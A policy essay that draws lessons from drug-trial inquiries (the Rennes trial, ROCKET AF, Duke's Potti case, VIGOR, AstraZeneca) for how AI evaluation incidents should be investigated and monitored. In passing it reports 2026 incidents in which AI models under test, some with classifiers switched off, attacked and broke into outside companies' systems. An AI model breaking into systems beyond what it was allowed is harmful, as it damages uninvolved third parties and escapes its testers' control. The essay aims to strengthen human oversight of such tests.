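Because Biotrial gave the sixth dose, the scientific committee had inferred that it did not suspect the drug. The IGAS inspectors were also able to correct this, because they had a letter Biotrial sent to the hospital the evening before that dose, which mentioned a possible link. Biotrial's staff had therefore suspected the drug and continued anyway, which is a more serious failing than not recognising the danger.

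### Who examined the regulator?

ANSM completed a review of its own approval of the trial on 27 January, 17 days after the first volunteer fell ill. Its scientific committee could not examine the approval. D'Autume and Duhamel explained that the committee was not suited to judging the agency because some of its experts regularly worked with ANSM, which also took part in the committee. The committee claimed complete independence from the agency, and its 12 unpaid members did exclude ANSM's staff from their deliberations.

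The inspectors examined the approval themselves and found that ANSM's assessor had filled in an outdated form. The current version would have required the assessor to check the intervals between doses and whether volunteers should receive the drug one after another. The trial lacked both safeguards. Using the right form might not have changed the decision, but ANSM would have had to take a position on them.

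IGAS criticised ANSM only mildly. It regretted that the agency had not commented on the dose increases but did not question the authorisation. When Touraine presented the report in May, she said that ANSM had followed the existing rules and that the rules needed strengthening (Le Quotidien du Médecin). IGAS works under the ministers for health and social affairs, and the health minister also oversees ANSM, so the inspectors were independent of ANSM but not of the government. They seem to have recognised the limits of the French inquiries, because they asked for an independent committee of international experts to re-examine how risky the drug had looked beforehand.

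They were also stricter with the ethics committee that had approved the trial. Biotrial had submitted 55 of the 72 drug trials the committee considered between 2013 and 2015, and the committee's website directed would-be volunteers to Biotrial. IGAS found no breach of the rules but thought such familiarity could make the committee less vigilant.

A leak in April raised more doubts about ANSM. Le Figaro obtained a confidential report by the agency that was much harsher than the published version, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Essai clinique mortel de Rennes, l'ANSM en accusation* (2016). One of ANSM's assessors had noted an effect on the nervous system after seeing lesions in animals, but the agency's clinical assessment had found no danger to the volunteers.

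ANSM can reasonably defend its scientific judgement. The expert committee thought the animal studies gave no grounds to expect this kind of injury, and IGAS described the lesions as few and hard to interpret. That does not excuse publishing a milder version, because readers needed to know about the assessor's concern to judge whether ANSM was right to discount it.

The inquiries also disagreed about an early symptom. According to the leaked report, low doses had caused double vision, which did not worry Biotrial. The scientists wrote that two volunteers on 10 mg had brief episodes of blurred vision, which was not double vision in the medical sense. IGAS thought Biotrial had no reason to stop the trial over these episodes but should have watched the next groups more closely for neurological problems. A single official report would probably have included only one of these interpretations.

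### What fell between the inquiries?

After the accident, doctors examined the volunteers from the earlier groups and diagnosed a stroke in someone who had taken 10 mg, but nobody told IGAS. Its inspectors later explained that their task was to establish responsibility for the accident, not to check the quality of the follow-up care. The scientific committee had reported in April that these examinations showed nothing that could be connected with the drug. The diagnosis and the committee's report may both be correct, if the doctors judged the stroke unrelated to the drug, but neither inquiry publicly explained this. In September, ANSM (2016) convened a second committee to review the volunteers' medical data and brain scans.

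The criminal inquiry was not fully separate from the regulator. According to IGAS, only the prosecutors could rule out that the volunteers had taken some other substance, but they used ANSM's laboratories to check the drug's purity. The London investigators had also used a public laboratory. Using the regulator's laboratories matters less than relying on its judgement would have, because others can easily repeat such tests.

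Running several inquiries at once also burdens the people who have to answer them. IGAS noted that public bodies at first bombarded Biotrial with uncoordinated requests while it was still dealing with sick volunteers.

### What did delay cost?

The most serious delays came before any inquiry began. The five volunteers still taking the drug received another dose because nobody telephoned in time. ANSM then waited three days for a formal report, whereas the MHRA had heard about the London injuries within one day. During those three days, ANSM could not warn anyone testing a similar drug. Nobody knew in January whether similar drugs were also dangerous, but the delay apparently did no harm, because the FDA later concluded that the toxicity was unique to BIA 10-2474, according to CenterWatch.

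A slow inquiry does less damage if someone takes precautions in the meantime. On the day of its interim report, the MHRA announced that it would not authorise first-in-human trials of this type of antibody without additional expert advice, BioWorld reported. Duff's group could then work until December without more volunteers being exposed to the same risk.

In France, IGAS described Biotrial's three failings in an interim note within weeks, but did not think they justified suspending the company's permission to run trials. In May, Touraine gave Biotrial a month to produce a safety plan or lose that permission. Biotrial said it had already begun one. Touraine also ordered inspections of every such trial centre in the country and an independent medical assessment of the 90 volunteers.

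### Who should examine AISI's decision?

AISI had a larger part in its incident than the medicines agencies had in theirs. The MHRA and ANSM approved trials that companies had designed, but AISI designed, approved and ran its own test. AISI and Anthropic have each since investigated the behaviour of Mythos 5. Like the work of ANSM's scientific committee, these studies explain what the dangerous product did but not how a public body came to permit the test.

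The French experience suggests that inspectors from outside AISI should investigate that second question. They should have the right to read AISI's approvals and risk assessments and to interview its staff without going through managers. They could check whether AISI had followed its own current procedures. An outdated form is easy to overlook, and an agency convinced that its decision was sound has little reason to look for one.

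Another part of the British government could do some of this. The IGAS investigation shows that government inspectors can uncover an agency's mistakes if they control their own conclusions, but its mild treatment of ANSM suggests that they are better at establishing facts than at blaming other parts of government. An inquiry into AISI would therefore need to publish enough evidence for readers to reach a harsher verdict than the inspectors did.

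Independent experts would be harder to find. D'Autume and Duhamel relied on ANSM's experts for much of the pharmacology, and could not settle a dispute between those experts and Bial about how the drug accumulated. Inspectors at AISI would face similar disputes over why Mythos 5 attacked. The closest equivalent to the international committee that IGAS requested would be foreign specialists with no ties to AISI, Anthropic or OpenAI.

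The inspectors would also need evidence from the developers, who had agreed to let AISI switch off their classifiers. IGAS could obtain Bial's and Biotrial's records because the health code already imposed duties on anyone running a drug trial. Without similar duties for AI tests, British inspectors might have access to all of AISI's emails but have to rely on Anthropic to provide its own voluntarily.

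## What happened when trial organisers re-checked their own work?

If the law doesn't require a company to hand over its records, outsiders depend on what the organisers of a test publish after checking their own work. The closest medical parallel to the faulty test environments of 2026 is ROCKET AF, a drug trial with about 14,000 patients in which a testing device gave inaccurate readings. An institute that had helped run the trial investigated and concluded that the faulty readings had not changed the result. European and American regulators broadly agreed, but some prominent doctors still did not trust the conclusion.

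### How could a blood test make a drug look safer?

Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heartbeat that can lead to blood clots and strokes. Doctors have long treated it with the blood thinner warfarin. Too much warfarin can cause bleeding and too little can allow clots (*Data on trial of anticoagulant is to be reanalyzed*, The BMJ). Doctors therefore measure how slowly a patient's blood clots, on a scale called the INR, and aim for a value between 2 and 3. Rivaroxaban, sold as Xarelto, comes in a fixed dose and doesn't need these tests. Bayer and Janssen, a Johnson & Johnson subsidiary, developed it and paid for the ROCKET AF trial to compare it with warfarin.

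Every patient took one real drug and a dummy version of the other, and had INR tests, so that neither doctors nor patients would know who was taking which drug. The European Medicines Agency's *Assessment report* (2016) describes how this worked. A portable device called INRatio displayed each result as a seven-digit code, which the doctor entered into an automated system. The system returned the real INR for a patient on warfarin and an invented one for a patient on rivaroxaban. The organisers told doctors to use no other INR test except in an emergency. These precautions protected the comparison between the drugs but also made it harder for a doctor to notice a wrong reading.

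Suppose a patient on warfarin has a true INR of 3.4, which is too high, but the device gives 2.8. The doctor leaves the dose alone instead of lowering it. Another patient has a true INR of 2.2, but the device gives 1.9, so the doctor may raise a dose that was already right. Both patients get too much warfarin and are more likely to bleed. Nobody adjusted the rivaroxaban dose to these readings, so only the warfarin group would bleed more, making rivaroxaban look safer than it was. The Hospitalist's *FDA says ROCKET AF trial results hold up* (2016) noted that the extra warfarin might also have prevented some strokes, which would have made rivaroxaban look less effective than it was.

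The trial had found similar rates of significant bleeding, with 14.9 events per 100 patient-years on rivaroxaban and 14.5 on warfarin. Fatal bleeding was rarer on rivaroxaban. The FDA approved the drug for these patients in 2011.

In December 2014 the device's manufacturer, Alere, warned that it could read too low in patients with certain conditions, such as severe anaemia or infection. The warning did not list the model that Janssen had bought for the trial, because Alere had compiled the list from a database that went back only to 2009. Bayer told the European agency that neither company had realised the warning might apply to ROCKET AF until September 2015.

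### What did Duke check first?

The Duke Clinical Research Institute, part of Duke University, had helped run ROCKET AF. During the trial, one of its doctors had been available to discuss patients whose INR readings were often out of range. In November 2015 the institute said it was conducting an "independent analysis", according to *Duke Reassessing Data From Trial Led By FDA Nominee* (2015), an article by the American watchdog group POGO. Janssen said it had recused itself from this work, so the analysis may have been independent of the company, but the institute was still checking a trial it had helped run.

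DAIC's *ROCKET AF Clinical Trial Executive Committee Releases Secondary Analysis* (2015) reported that the trial's executive committee announced in December that the results still held. Manesh Patel and Anne Hellkamp of Duke and Keith Fox of the University of Edinburgh published the details in February in a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Duke's institute paid for the analysis, but Patel had received funding from Johnson & Johnson, and Fox from Bayer and Janssen, according to Healio's *Efficacy, safety outcomes in ROCKET AF unaffected by device malfunction* (2016).

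The trial organisers divided the patients by whether they had any of the conditions in Alere's warning. The 63% who had none should have received accurate readings, and among them the two drugs compared much as they had in the whole trial. The other patients bled more on both drugs. If low readings had caused extra bleeding on warfarin, rivaroxaban should have looked especially safe in this group, but major bleeding tended to be relatively more common on rivaroxaban.

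This was a sensible test if Alere had correctly identified the patients at risk. Patient Care's *New analyses only partly defuse ROCKET AF trial concerns* reported that Deborah Cohen, an editor at The BMJ, thought the test had a "fundamental flaw" because it assumed that the defect affected only certain subgroups. Cohen and the cardiologist Harlan Krumholz wanted to know why nobody had compared the device's readings with blood samples from the trial's laboratory.

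### What did the laboratory data show?

The organisers had sent blood samples from more than 5,000 warfarin patients to a central laboratory 12 and 24 weeks after the patients joined the trial. They originally collected the samples to study rivaroxaban's effect on clotting, but could also use them to check the device directly. The February letter did not mention the samples.

The blog 1boringoldman quotes a New York Times article on how this happened. One of the journal's peer reviewers had asked whether laboratory data existed for a comparison. The editors rephrased the question, asking Duke whether it had such data from throughout the trial. Duke truthfully said no, since it had data from only two points. The journal's editor in chief, Jeffrey Drazen, learned of the laboratory results when a reporter asked about them.

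Lawyers for patients suing the drug companies accused the companies of misleading the journal by staying silent, though the lawyers had an obvious interest in making that claim. The journal's editors did not believe that the authors had withheld information, according to CBS News (*Did heart drug makers withhold data from leading medical journal?*). A spokeswoman for Duke's institute told The Duke Chronicle (2016) that the institute had not considered the data relevant to that analysis.

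Duke's explanation is hard to accept, although the evidence doesn't establish deception. The samples were the best available evidence of how the device had performed during the trial. Bayer had given the European agency a comparison based on them in November, about three months before the journal published a letter without that evidence.

At week 12, the device and laboratory readings fell in the same INR range for 62% of the 5,766 patients tested. The device reading was in a lower range for 34% and a higher range for 4%. On average, the device's readings were about 13% below the laboratory's. The errors were similar whether or not patients had the conditions listed in Alere's warning. The agency concluded that Bayer's first analyses, which had relied on that warning, did not seem to have captured the problem.

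Robert Powell, a pharmacy researcher at the University of North Carolina, wrote to the journal that this finding negated the fundamental assumption of Duke's analysis as well. He also identified the most dangerous errors, which occurred in 219 of the 767 patients whose laboratory INR was above 4. For those patients, the device had shown a value of 3 or less, so a doctor would have seen no reason to lower the dose.

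In July, Patel, Hellkamp and Fox (2016) replied to Powell in *Point-of-Care Warfarin Monitoring in the ROCKET AF Trial* with their own analysis of the laboratory data. They confirmed that the errors were unrelated to the listed conditions, but found a discrepancy in only 13% of the warfarin patients' samples, whereas the European figures imply disagreement in 38%. Both figures are correct, because Duke used a more lenient industry standard that allows a device to differ from the laboratory by up to 30% when the INR is 2 or higher. Under that standard, a reading of 2.9 agrees with a laboratory value of 3.2, although only the second is above the target range. Even so, the device fell short of the 90% agreement that the FDA requires.

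The table shows how much the choice of method affected the comparison of major and other clinically relevant bleeding. A ratio above 1 means more bleeding on rivaroxaban.

| Analysis | Treatment of the faulty readings | Ratio of bleeding, rivaroxaban to warfarin |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, 2011 | Assumed they were correct | 1.03 |
| Bayer's strictest early analysis, October 2015 | Left out patients with conditions in the warning | 1.08 |
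| European Medicines Agency, February 2016 | Subtracted bleeding that the device might have caused | 1.10 |
| Patel and colleagues, July 2016 | Kept only patients whose readings agreed with the laboratory at both points | 0.92 |

None of these ratios would have made rivaroxaban look much more dangerous than warfarin. But a reader who saw only the last one would think the faulty device had, if anything, made rivaroxaban look worse. Patel and colleagues acknowledged that a full answer would require laboratory values from throughout the trial, which did not exist.

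### Why did the regulators uphold the result?

The European agency had asked for a rough calculation of how much harm the device could have done. Among warfarin patients with laboratory results from both points, those whose device readings had been too low had 14.63 bleeding events per 100 patient-years, against 12.21 for the others, or about 1.2 times as many. If 34% of all warfarin patients had low readings, and the readings caused the whole difference, the device's share of the bleeding would be

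(0.34 × 0.2) ÷ (1 + 0.34 × 0.2) ≈ 6%.

Subtracting that share reduces the warfarin group's rate from 14.52 to 13.60, which raises the ratio from 1.03 to 1.10. Fatal bleeding would still be about half as common on rivaroxaban as on warfarin.

The readings probably did not cause the whole difference. Rivaroxaban patients whose device and laboratory results disagreed also bled more than other rivaroxaban patients, though nobody had changed their treatment because of a reading, so some patients with inaccurate readings were probably more likely to bleed anyway. Major bleeding on warfarin was also about as common in ROCKET AF as in three trials of competing drugs.

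Another of the agency's arguments is weaker because it relies on the device that read too low. The agency reasoned that warfarin patients in ROCKET AF had often been below the target range, which should have made them less likely to bleed, but some of those patients may have been in range.

The agency decided in February 2016 that the drug's benefits still outweighed its risks. In October the FDA (2016) concluded that the effects on strokes and bleeding had been "minimal". It thought the device had "quite likely" led doctors to give too much warfarin, but expected the clinical effect to be "quite modest", according to Fierce Pharma's *Countering Xarelto critics, FDA backs clot buster's benefits despite study's faulty device*.

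The FDA had its own conflicts of interest. It had approved rivaroxaban based on this trial, and its commissioner, Robert Califf, had co-chaired the trial before joining the agency. Califf recused himself, but POGO's *FDA Says Faulty Devices Had "Minimal" Impact on Trial* pointed out that his staff were still in effect assessing their boss's work.

Cohen (2016) reported in *Manufacturer failed to disclose faulty device in rivaroxaban trial*, two weeks before the FDA announced its conclusion, that Janssen had known of problems with the device during the trial. Doctors in the trial had doubted the device's accuracy from early on, and Janssen had set up a programme to recheck readings. Janssen did not share the results with the trial's safety monitoring board, or with the FDA before it approved the drug. Bayer's executives had known of the doubts but, according to Cohen, learned of the programme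 only in 2016. Bayer denied withholding safety data.

This changes the history that the companies had given regulators, though not the bleeding figures. The European agency had accepted in February that Bayer was unaware of any potential effect on the trial until September 2015. The agency's statisticians could test Bayer's calculations against the laboratory data, but the agency relied heavily on the companies for its account of who knew what.

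### What did Duke's outside reviewers not see?

Duke University had already seen a review fail even though outsiders carried it out. Anil Potti, a cancer researcher there, and his senior colleague Joseph Nevins had published a method for using the activity of a tumour's genes to predict which chemotherapy would work. Duke then began trials that used the predictions to choose patients' treatment. Keith Baggerly and Kevin Coombes, statisticians at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas, could not reproduce the published results. They found that lists of genes had shifted by one row and that tumour cells that responded to a drug had been labelled as resistant to it. This mislabelling could lead a doctor to choose the drug least likely to help.

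In autumn 2009, after Baggerly and Coombes published their criticism and the National Cancer Institute raised concerns, Duke stopped enrolling patients. Its ethics committee brought in two outside statisticians and asked them whether Potti's team had dealt with the errors that MD Anderson had reported, and whether the methods used in the trials were valid.

During the review, Baggerly and Coombes examined data that Potti's team had newly posted online. In November they sent Duke a further report showing that many samples in one of the tests of the method were mislabelled. Nevins objected to giving the reviewers this report because it might bias them, and Duke's administrators withheld it. The reviewers used data from the team under review and found the approach sound. Duke restarted the trials in early 2010.

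A news report unrelated to the statistics led to the error's discovery. In July 2010 *The Cancer Letter*, a newsletter on cancer research, reported that Potti had falsely claimed to be a Rhodes scholar. Duke suspended the trials again and put Potti on leave. Nevins then went back to the original records and found that they did not match the data behind the published results. Journals began retracting the papers that autumn, and in 2015 a federal office found that Potti had committed research misconduct.

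Nevins's worry about bias had some basis, since reviewers who read a forceful criticism may start looking for confirmation. But Duke could have asked Potti's team to answer the new report and given the reviewers both documents. The reviewers' independence did little good while Duke decided what they saw. Something similar happened in ROCKET AF, where the journal's editors reworded the peer reviewer's question before it reached the people who had the answer.

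### Can a self-check be right and still fail?

A self-check can reach the right answer even if outsiders cannot verify it or do not believe it. Duke's February letter on ROCKET AF was probably right that rivaroxaban remained a reasonable alternative to warfarin, but it relied on a false assumption about which patients the device had affected and left out the data that would have exposed the mistake. Readers could not have verified its conclusion. In July, Duke published tables of the laboratory comparison, which let readers check much more, but they still lacked the individual patients' records. Krumholz said that Johnson & Johnson had agreed to share the trial data and that Bayer had refused.

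Experts disagreed about whether to trust the FDA's conclusion. MedPage Today's *FDA Reaffirms Safety and Efficacy of Rivaroxaban* (2016) reported that Sanjay Kaul, a cardiologist who had served on the FDA's advisory panel for the drug, accepted it and hoped the sceptics would too. Cohen was not fully convinced, pointing out that by the FDA's own estimate the ratio for major bleeding could be as high as 1.16. Steven Nissen, who had voted against approval on the same panel, thought nobody could work out afterwards what an accurate device would have shown. More openness would not have removed Nissen's doubt, but the missing laboratory data gave people a second reason for distrust, which Duke could easily have avoided.

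Kaul had said earlier that an independent party should ideally do the reanalysis, according to MDedge's *New ROCKET-AF review claims faulty INR monitoring device didn’t affect results*. He cited the RECORD trial of a diabetes drug, which Duke researchers with no role in the trial had re-examined. Duke therefore had the expertise to reanalyse ROCKET AF, but it was not independent of that trial.

By contrast, the review of Potti's work was wrong, but Duke believed it enough to resume treating patients. An institution that wants reassurance may trust a favourable review too readily, and outsiders may doubt a correct one, so neither reaction reliably shows whether a self-check was sound.

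### What should an AI evaluator release?

An evaluator that re-checks its tests should publish the rule it used to select runs for review and explain why it chose that rule. Duke concentrated on the conditions in Alere's warning, which was a reasonable list but turned out to be wrong. Anthropic's July 2026 search missed the January break-in because its list had a similar problem. Evaluators should therefore also check a random sample of the runs they left out and publish the result.

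Organisations that re-check their own work should also list every kind of record that could bear on the question, including those they did not use. ROCKET AF's laboratory samples were valuable because they measured the same patients on the same days by a different method. An AI evaluator could similarly compare its transcripts with a hosting company's network logs, which would show any internet connections regardless of what the model or the test's designers believed. If the logs cover only two days of a three-month test, the evaluator should say so without being asked.

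The counts need definitions because "incidents" might mean runs that contacted an outside machine, runs that tried to break into one, or runs that succeeded. The three counts could differ as much as Duke's 13% and the European 38%. Publishing all three, with the total number of runs, would let readers apply their own standard.

A re-check should cover the test's results as well as the damage. The published accounts of the 2026 incidents focus on what models did to outsiders, but the models' scores may be unreliable too. The evaluator should identify every score that came from the faulty environment and say whether correcting it would change a conclusion. To do this, the evaluator needs records of which settings produced which results. The European agency told Bayer that sponsors must keep the equivalent records for medical devices even after a trial ends.

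ROCKET AF's reanalysis tested whether rivaroxaban still compared well with warfarin. It did not address whether the faulty device had put the warfarin patients at unnecessary risk, which Cohen also wanted to know. An evaluator could likewise show that its scores were sound and still owe an explanation to the companies its models attacked.

The evaluator's account should also include any early warnings. If an engineer had questioned the internet connection months before a break-in, an evaluator that published only its corrected figures would, like Janssen, be leaving out an early warning.

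Any outside reviewers should receive the original logs directly from the systems that recorded them, and critics should be able to write to the reviewers without going through the evaluator. The final report should include the questions the reviewers received, the criticisms and the evaluator's replies, and a list of anything the evaluator withheld. The evaluator can leave out of the public version any material that would expose victims' data or give attackers a working method, but the reviewers still need to see it.

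Duke could not go back and give some 7,000 patients the right dose of warfarin, but an AI evaluator can rerun the same test with the internet connection closed, as long as it has kept the environment and the developer has kept the model. Publishing the new scores beside the old ones would address doubts like Nissen's better than any statistical adjustment.

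## Could a data monitoring committee serve as a model for AI incidents?

Duke picked its outside reviewers only after critics had attacked Potti's work, and then decided what those reviewers could read. Many drug trials have a data monitoring committee (DMC) of outside experts, also called a safety monitoring board, in place before the first patient enrols. The committee reviews the results as they accumulate and advises the sponsor whether to continue. A similar panel for AI tests could agree its rules with developers and evaluators before an incident occurs.

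### Why do trials have these committees?

A trial of a heart treatment can run for years at dozens of hospitals. Someone has to check the results before it ends, because one of the treatments may be killing patients. The doctors running the trial are poorly placed to do this because they helped design it and often hope the treatment works. The Greenberg Report, which advisers led by Bernard Greenberg gave to the US National Heart Institute in 1967, recommended that senior experts who were not supplying data to a trial should oversee it.

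Data monitoring committees were first used in government trials, and drug companies began using them widely in the 1990s, according to the FDA's draft guidance *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024). The draft would replace guidance from 2006. In July 2026 the FDA still listed it as neither final nor in effect, and no final version seems to have appeared since.

Both the guidance and the draft are only advice. The FDA strongly recommends a committee when patients risk death or serious illness, but its regulations require one only for certain emergency research on people who have not given consent.

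### Who sees the results?

Many trials randomly assign patients to a new drug or a comparison treatment, and neither the patients nor their doctors know who gets which. Usually only the data monitoring committee and an independent statistician can see how the two groups compare. If the sponsor knew that its drug was doing slightly worse, it might switch to a measure of success that made the drug look better. Doctors who heard that the drug was doing better might no longer want their next patient's treatment to be chosen at random. Early differences are often due to chance, so the sponsor and the doctors could both be reacting to an effect that doesn't exist.

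The independent statistician prepares the comparisons but has no vote and no role in changing the trial. *The Role of SDAC in Health Model* (2019) describes an arrangement for company trials in which a separate statistical centre supports the committee and another centre manages the data. An outsider may know the trial less well than the sponsor's statisticians, so the FDA wants the independent statistician to have enough time to study the design and the data.

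Committee meetings usually have two parts. The sponsor, the trial's doctors and sometimes FDA staff can attend the open session, which covers matters such as recruitment and missing data. Everyone except the committee and the independent statistician then leaves, and the committee compares the treatment groups in a closed session. Afterwards the committee may call the sponsor back and give its advice.

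The committee usually advises the sponsor to continue the trial. Its written report may consist of that single sentence, to avoid revealing anything about the results. The committee can also recommend lowering the dose, excluding patients at greater risk, warning participants, suspending enrolment or ending the trial.

The sponsor makes the decision. The British DAMOCLES study, published as *Issues in data monitoring and interim analysis of trials* (2005), found general but not unanimous support for this, on the grounds that the organisers are ultimately responsible for the trial. A sponsor that receives a warning of serious harm must investigate whether the rules require it to tell the FDA. The 2024 draft also asks sponsors to pass on every safety recommendation. In either case, the FDA normally hears from the sponsor, not the committee.

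### What does the charter fix in advance?

The committee works under a charter, a set of written rules that the FDA wants every member to agree to before seeing any comparative results, and ideally before the first patient enrols. The charter sets out who may attend each session, how to handle conflicts of interest, who prepares and stores the reports, how many members must be present, and what the committee may recommend. Writing these rules before any results exist prevents people from tailoring them to a result.

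Advarra warns in *The Data Monitoring Committee Charter Is Now a Strategic Governance Document* (2026) that if the charter leaves something out, trial staff may have to invent a procedure during a crisis. Advarra sells help with charters, but METR's experience supports the warning. METR and OpenAI had to agree on terms after the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI set the dates.

The DAMOCLES researchers drew up a model charter. They suggested that committee members meet early, discuss how they would respond to hypothetical results, and practise on a dummy report with empty tables. They thought four or five members would suit many trials, because one person can easily dominate a very small group and people in a large one may keep quiet. Their charter also includes the question of who will settle a disagreement between the committee and the organisers. One option is a joint meeting chaired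 by an outsider.

Outsiders generally do not review these charters, and *Bringing data monitoring committee charters into the sunlight* (2023) argues for making them public.

A charter can include or refer to a stopping rule, which says how large a difference between the groups should make the committee consider ending the trial. Suppose two groups of equal size have had 50 heart attacks between them, 33 on the new drug and 17 on the comparison drug. If the drugs were equally safe, each heart attack would be like a coin toss, equally likely to fall in either group. A simple measure of how surprising the split is divides the difference by the square root of the total:

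(33 − 17) ÷ √50 ≈ 2.3.

A charter might require the committee to consider stopping for harm if this score passes 2, but for benefit only if it passes 3. Here the committee would consider stopping for harm. If the numbers were reversed, with only 17 heart attacks on the new drug, the trial would continue until the benefit was clearer. The FDA's draft supports usually requiring less proof of harm than of benefit before ending a trial.

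Repeated checks are another reason for strict limits. If a committee compares two identical treatments five times at regular intervals and stops whenever a difference passes the usual 5% test, it will wrongly find a difference in about 14% of trials. According to *Early methodological developments for clinical trials*, the Greenberg Report's call for periodic reviews stimulated research on statistical methods for conducting them. Committees still treat the limits as guides, because a single score cannot capture how severe a harm is or how much the drug helps.

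### What did the VIGOR committee do about heart attacks?

Merck's VIGOR trial compared its painkiller Vioxx with an older drug, naproxen, in 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis, according to *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors*. Merck wanted to know whether Vioxx did less damage to the stomach and gut. Patients on Vioxx had about half as many serious cases of this damage as those on naproxen, but they had more heart attacks.

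The trial's five-member committee could see the heart problems increasing. Health Care Renewal's *Allegations of Conflicts of Interest* (2006) quotes at length from a 2006 National Public Radio (NPR) investigation of the committee's response. At its last meeting, in December 1999, the committee decided that the problems were not serious enough to stop the trial, but asked Merck to analyse them as soon as possible. Merck wanted to wait, but the committee's chair, the rheumatologist Michael Weinblatt, insisted. Merck then proposed counting only the heart problems reported by a date one month before the trial ended, and Weinblatt agreed.

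Because of that date, Merck left three of the 20 heart attacks on Vioxx out of its article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The article reported 17 heart attacks on Vioxx and four on naproxen, a little over four times as many, when the full count was five times as many.

Schnitzer, a researcher who had run trials of all the major drugs of this type, told Pharm Exec that the committee had set the date itself. Schnitzer was working for a company that had recently made a deal with Merck. Both accounts could be true if Merck proposed the date and the committee adopted it.

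When Weinblatt became chair, he and his wife owned $73,000 of Merck stock. Soon after accepting the cut-off, while some patients were still taking the trial drugs, he signed a contract to advise Merck for 12 days over two years at $5,000 a day. Another member, David Bjorkman, told NPR that he had not spoken for Merck while on the committee, then checked his records and found that he had given presentations for the company in 1999. A Merck employee attended every meeting, including the private deliberations, and wrote the minutes.

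Weinblatt said that he had always used his independent judgement and that the committee had finished its work before he signed the contract. Merck's lawyer said the employee had not stifled discussion. The evidence doesn't show that money changed any decision, and Weinblatt pressed Merck for an analysis it wanted to postpone.

The committee also could not tell whether Vioxx was causing heart attacks or naproxen was preventing them, because nobody in the trial took a placebo. Curt Furberg, a professor at Wake Forest University, pointed to the lack of evidence that naproxen prevented heart attacks. He and two other experts thought in retrospect that the trial should have ended early. That judgment is easier to make once the final results are known, but the committee's uncertainty was a good reason to want every heart attack counted.

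The committee consisted of rheumatologists, gastroenterologists and a biostatistician. One response to *What have we learnt from Vioxx?*, an article in The BMJ, defended Merck and called this a "fitting line-up" for a study of stomach and gut problems in arthritis patients. The line-up suited the harm Merck expected, but the committee apparently had no heart specialist to help it assess the heart problems that appeared.

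The safety committee of a later trial stopped the trial immediately, and Merck then withdrew Vioxx in 2004, according to NPR's *Q&A* (2006). The trial compared Vioxx with a placebo, so naproxen could not explain the difference.

Even a compromised committee may be better than none. Psaty and Kronmal (2008) examined deaths in other Merck trials of Vioxx. Merck reported to the FDA that 29 patients had died on Vioxx and 17 on placebo, using a method that made the risk look smaller. Analyses that Merck did not promptly share put the risk of death on Vioxx at about three times the risk on placebo. When the FDA asked questions in December 2001, Merck revealed that one of the trials had no safety committee, so nobody outside the company had been responsible for comparing deaths in that trial as they happened.

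### How did AstraZeneca's committee make itself heard?

On 22 March 2021, AstraZeneca announced that its Covid-19 vaccine was 79% effective against symptomatic illness in a trial of more than 32,000 people, most of them in the United States. The company based this figure on 141 cases recorded up to 17 February. The trial's safety committee, which the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had set up to oversee several companies' vaccine trials, had seen later, less favourable data. It told AstraZeneca and the government agencies supporting the trial that the company might have used outdated information.

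One of those agencies, the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, published the committee's concern within a day and urged AstraZeneca to release up-to-date figures. American newspapers then obtained the committee's letter, which put the vaccine's efficacy at 69% to 74%. On 25 March AstraZeneca published a fuller analysis of 190 cases, in which it lowered its efficacy figure from 79% to 76% but still reported complete protection against severe illness.

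AstraZeneca could fairly reply that the first figure came from a planned interim analysis and that the correction was small. The public dispute may also have damaged trust in an effective vaccine during a pandemic. But people who read the first announcement could not have known that the committee had seen worse results.

Both disputes involved a cut-off date that favoured the company. Merck's committee raised its concern with Merck, and the public did not learn of their exchange for years. AstraZeneca's committee also reported to a public agency, which could publish the objection without the company's permission. This explains how the public found out so quickly, but it may not explain the whole difference between the two cases, because the committees were also appointed by different parties.

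### Which parts would work for AI?

A panel appointed before an incident could begin work as soon as it received an alert. Its charter could require the investigation to start with the earliest sign of the behaviour and continue until the panel was satisfied that the behaviour had stopped, so that the developer could not choose the dates.

Both the developer and the evaluator could sign the charter. If Irregular had signed one as a condition of its work for Anthropic, it would already have agreed to provide its records and let investigators interview its staff.

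AI testing also needs someone in the independent statistician's role. A small technical team could receive logs directly from the test machines and the hosting company, then prepare them for the panel. The team would need to know the test environment well without working for whoever built it. The charter should require both companies to disclose their internal checks, since Janssen never showed the ROCKET AF trial's committee the checks it had run on the faulty device.

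Conflict checks would be harder to copy. The FDA says committee members should have no continuing financial relationship with the sponsor or its direct competitors, apart from payment for their committee work. But it warns that too rigid a definition of independence can exclude the most knowledgeable researchers, which is a particular danger in AI. A standing panel could deal with this by having more members than any one case needs. Each member would declare ties to every developer and evaluator, and those with ties to a contributor to the incident would recuse themselves.

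Not every AI test needs a panel. In November 2026 the NIH proposed extending its monitoring rules from trials to all the clinical research it supports, with closer oversight of riskier studies, according to CITI Program's *Draft Update to Data and Safety Monitoring Policy*. Developers and evaluators could likewise reserve the panel for tests in which a model has internet access or runs without its usual safeguards. The companies that models broke into in 2026 had not agreed to take part in a test, so their position is closest to that of patients in the emergency research for which the FDA requires a committee.

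### Where does the comparison break down?

A drug trial's committee might meet once or twice a year, but an AI evaluation may last only two or three days. The FDA doubts that a committee is practical for short trials, but suggests planned pauses, for instance before doctors increase the dose. An AI evaluator could similarly pause before opening an internet connection or switching off a developer's classifiers.

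A trial committee often needs to compare two groups because events such as heart attacks also happen to people who don't take the drug. The FDA recognises that for some rare reactions, a single case can be enough to implicate the drug. A break-in by an AI agent is more like one of these reactions, because the logs can show which agent did it. A stopping rule for AI could therefore end a run and suspend similar runs after one unauthorised action against a real outside system.

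An AI incident panel also has less reason for secrecy than a trial committee, which keeps its comparisons confidential because knowledge of them could bias the rest of the trial. Once an evaluator has stopped an AI test, that risk mostly disappears, so the panel could publish most of its reasoning.

The largest gap is that a DMC reviews results, not people's conduct. The VIGOR committee's job was to judge whether patients should keep taking Vioxx, and it had no mandate to find out what Merck's managers knew. Merck's board later commissioned an inquiry from John Martin, a former federal judge. The Los Angeles Times' *Merck-Funded Study Backs It on Vioxx Issue* reported that the inquiry took 20 months, cost Merck about $21 million and concluded that management had "acted with integrity". A panel investigating the Irregular incidents would also need to read emails and interview managers, which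 requires different skills from reading logs.

The VIGOR committee could not credibly have investigated the affair, because its own decisions were part of what went wrong. An AI panel would have the same problem if it approved a test or watched it live. If its members saw a warning and let the test continue, they would have contributed to the incident. The people who monitor a test should therefore not be the ones who investigate it, even if both groups work under one charter.

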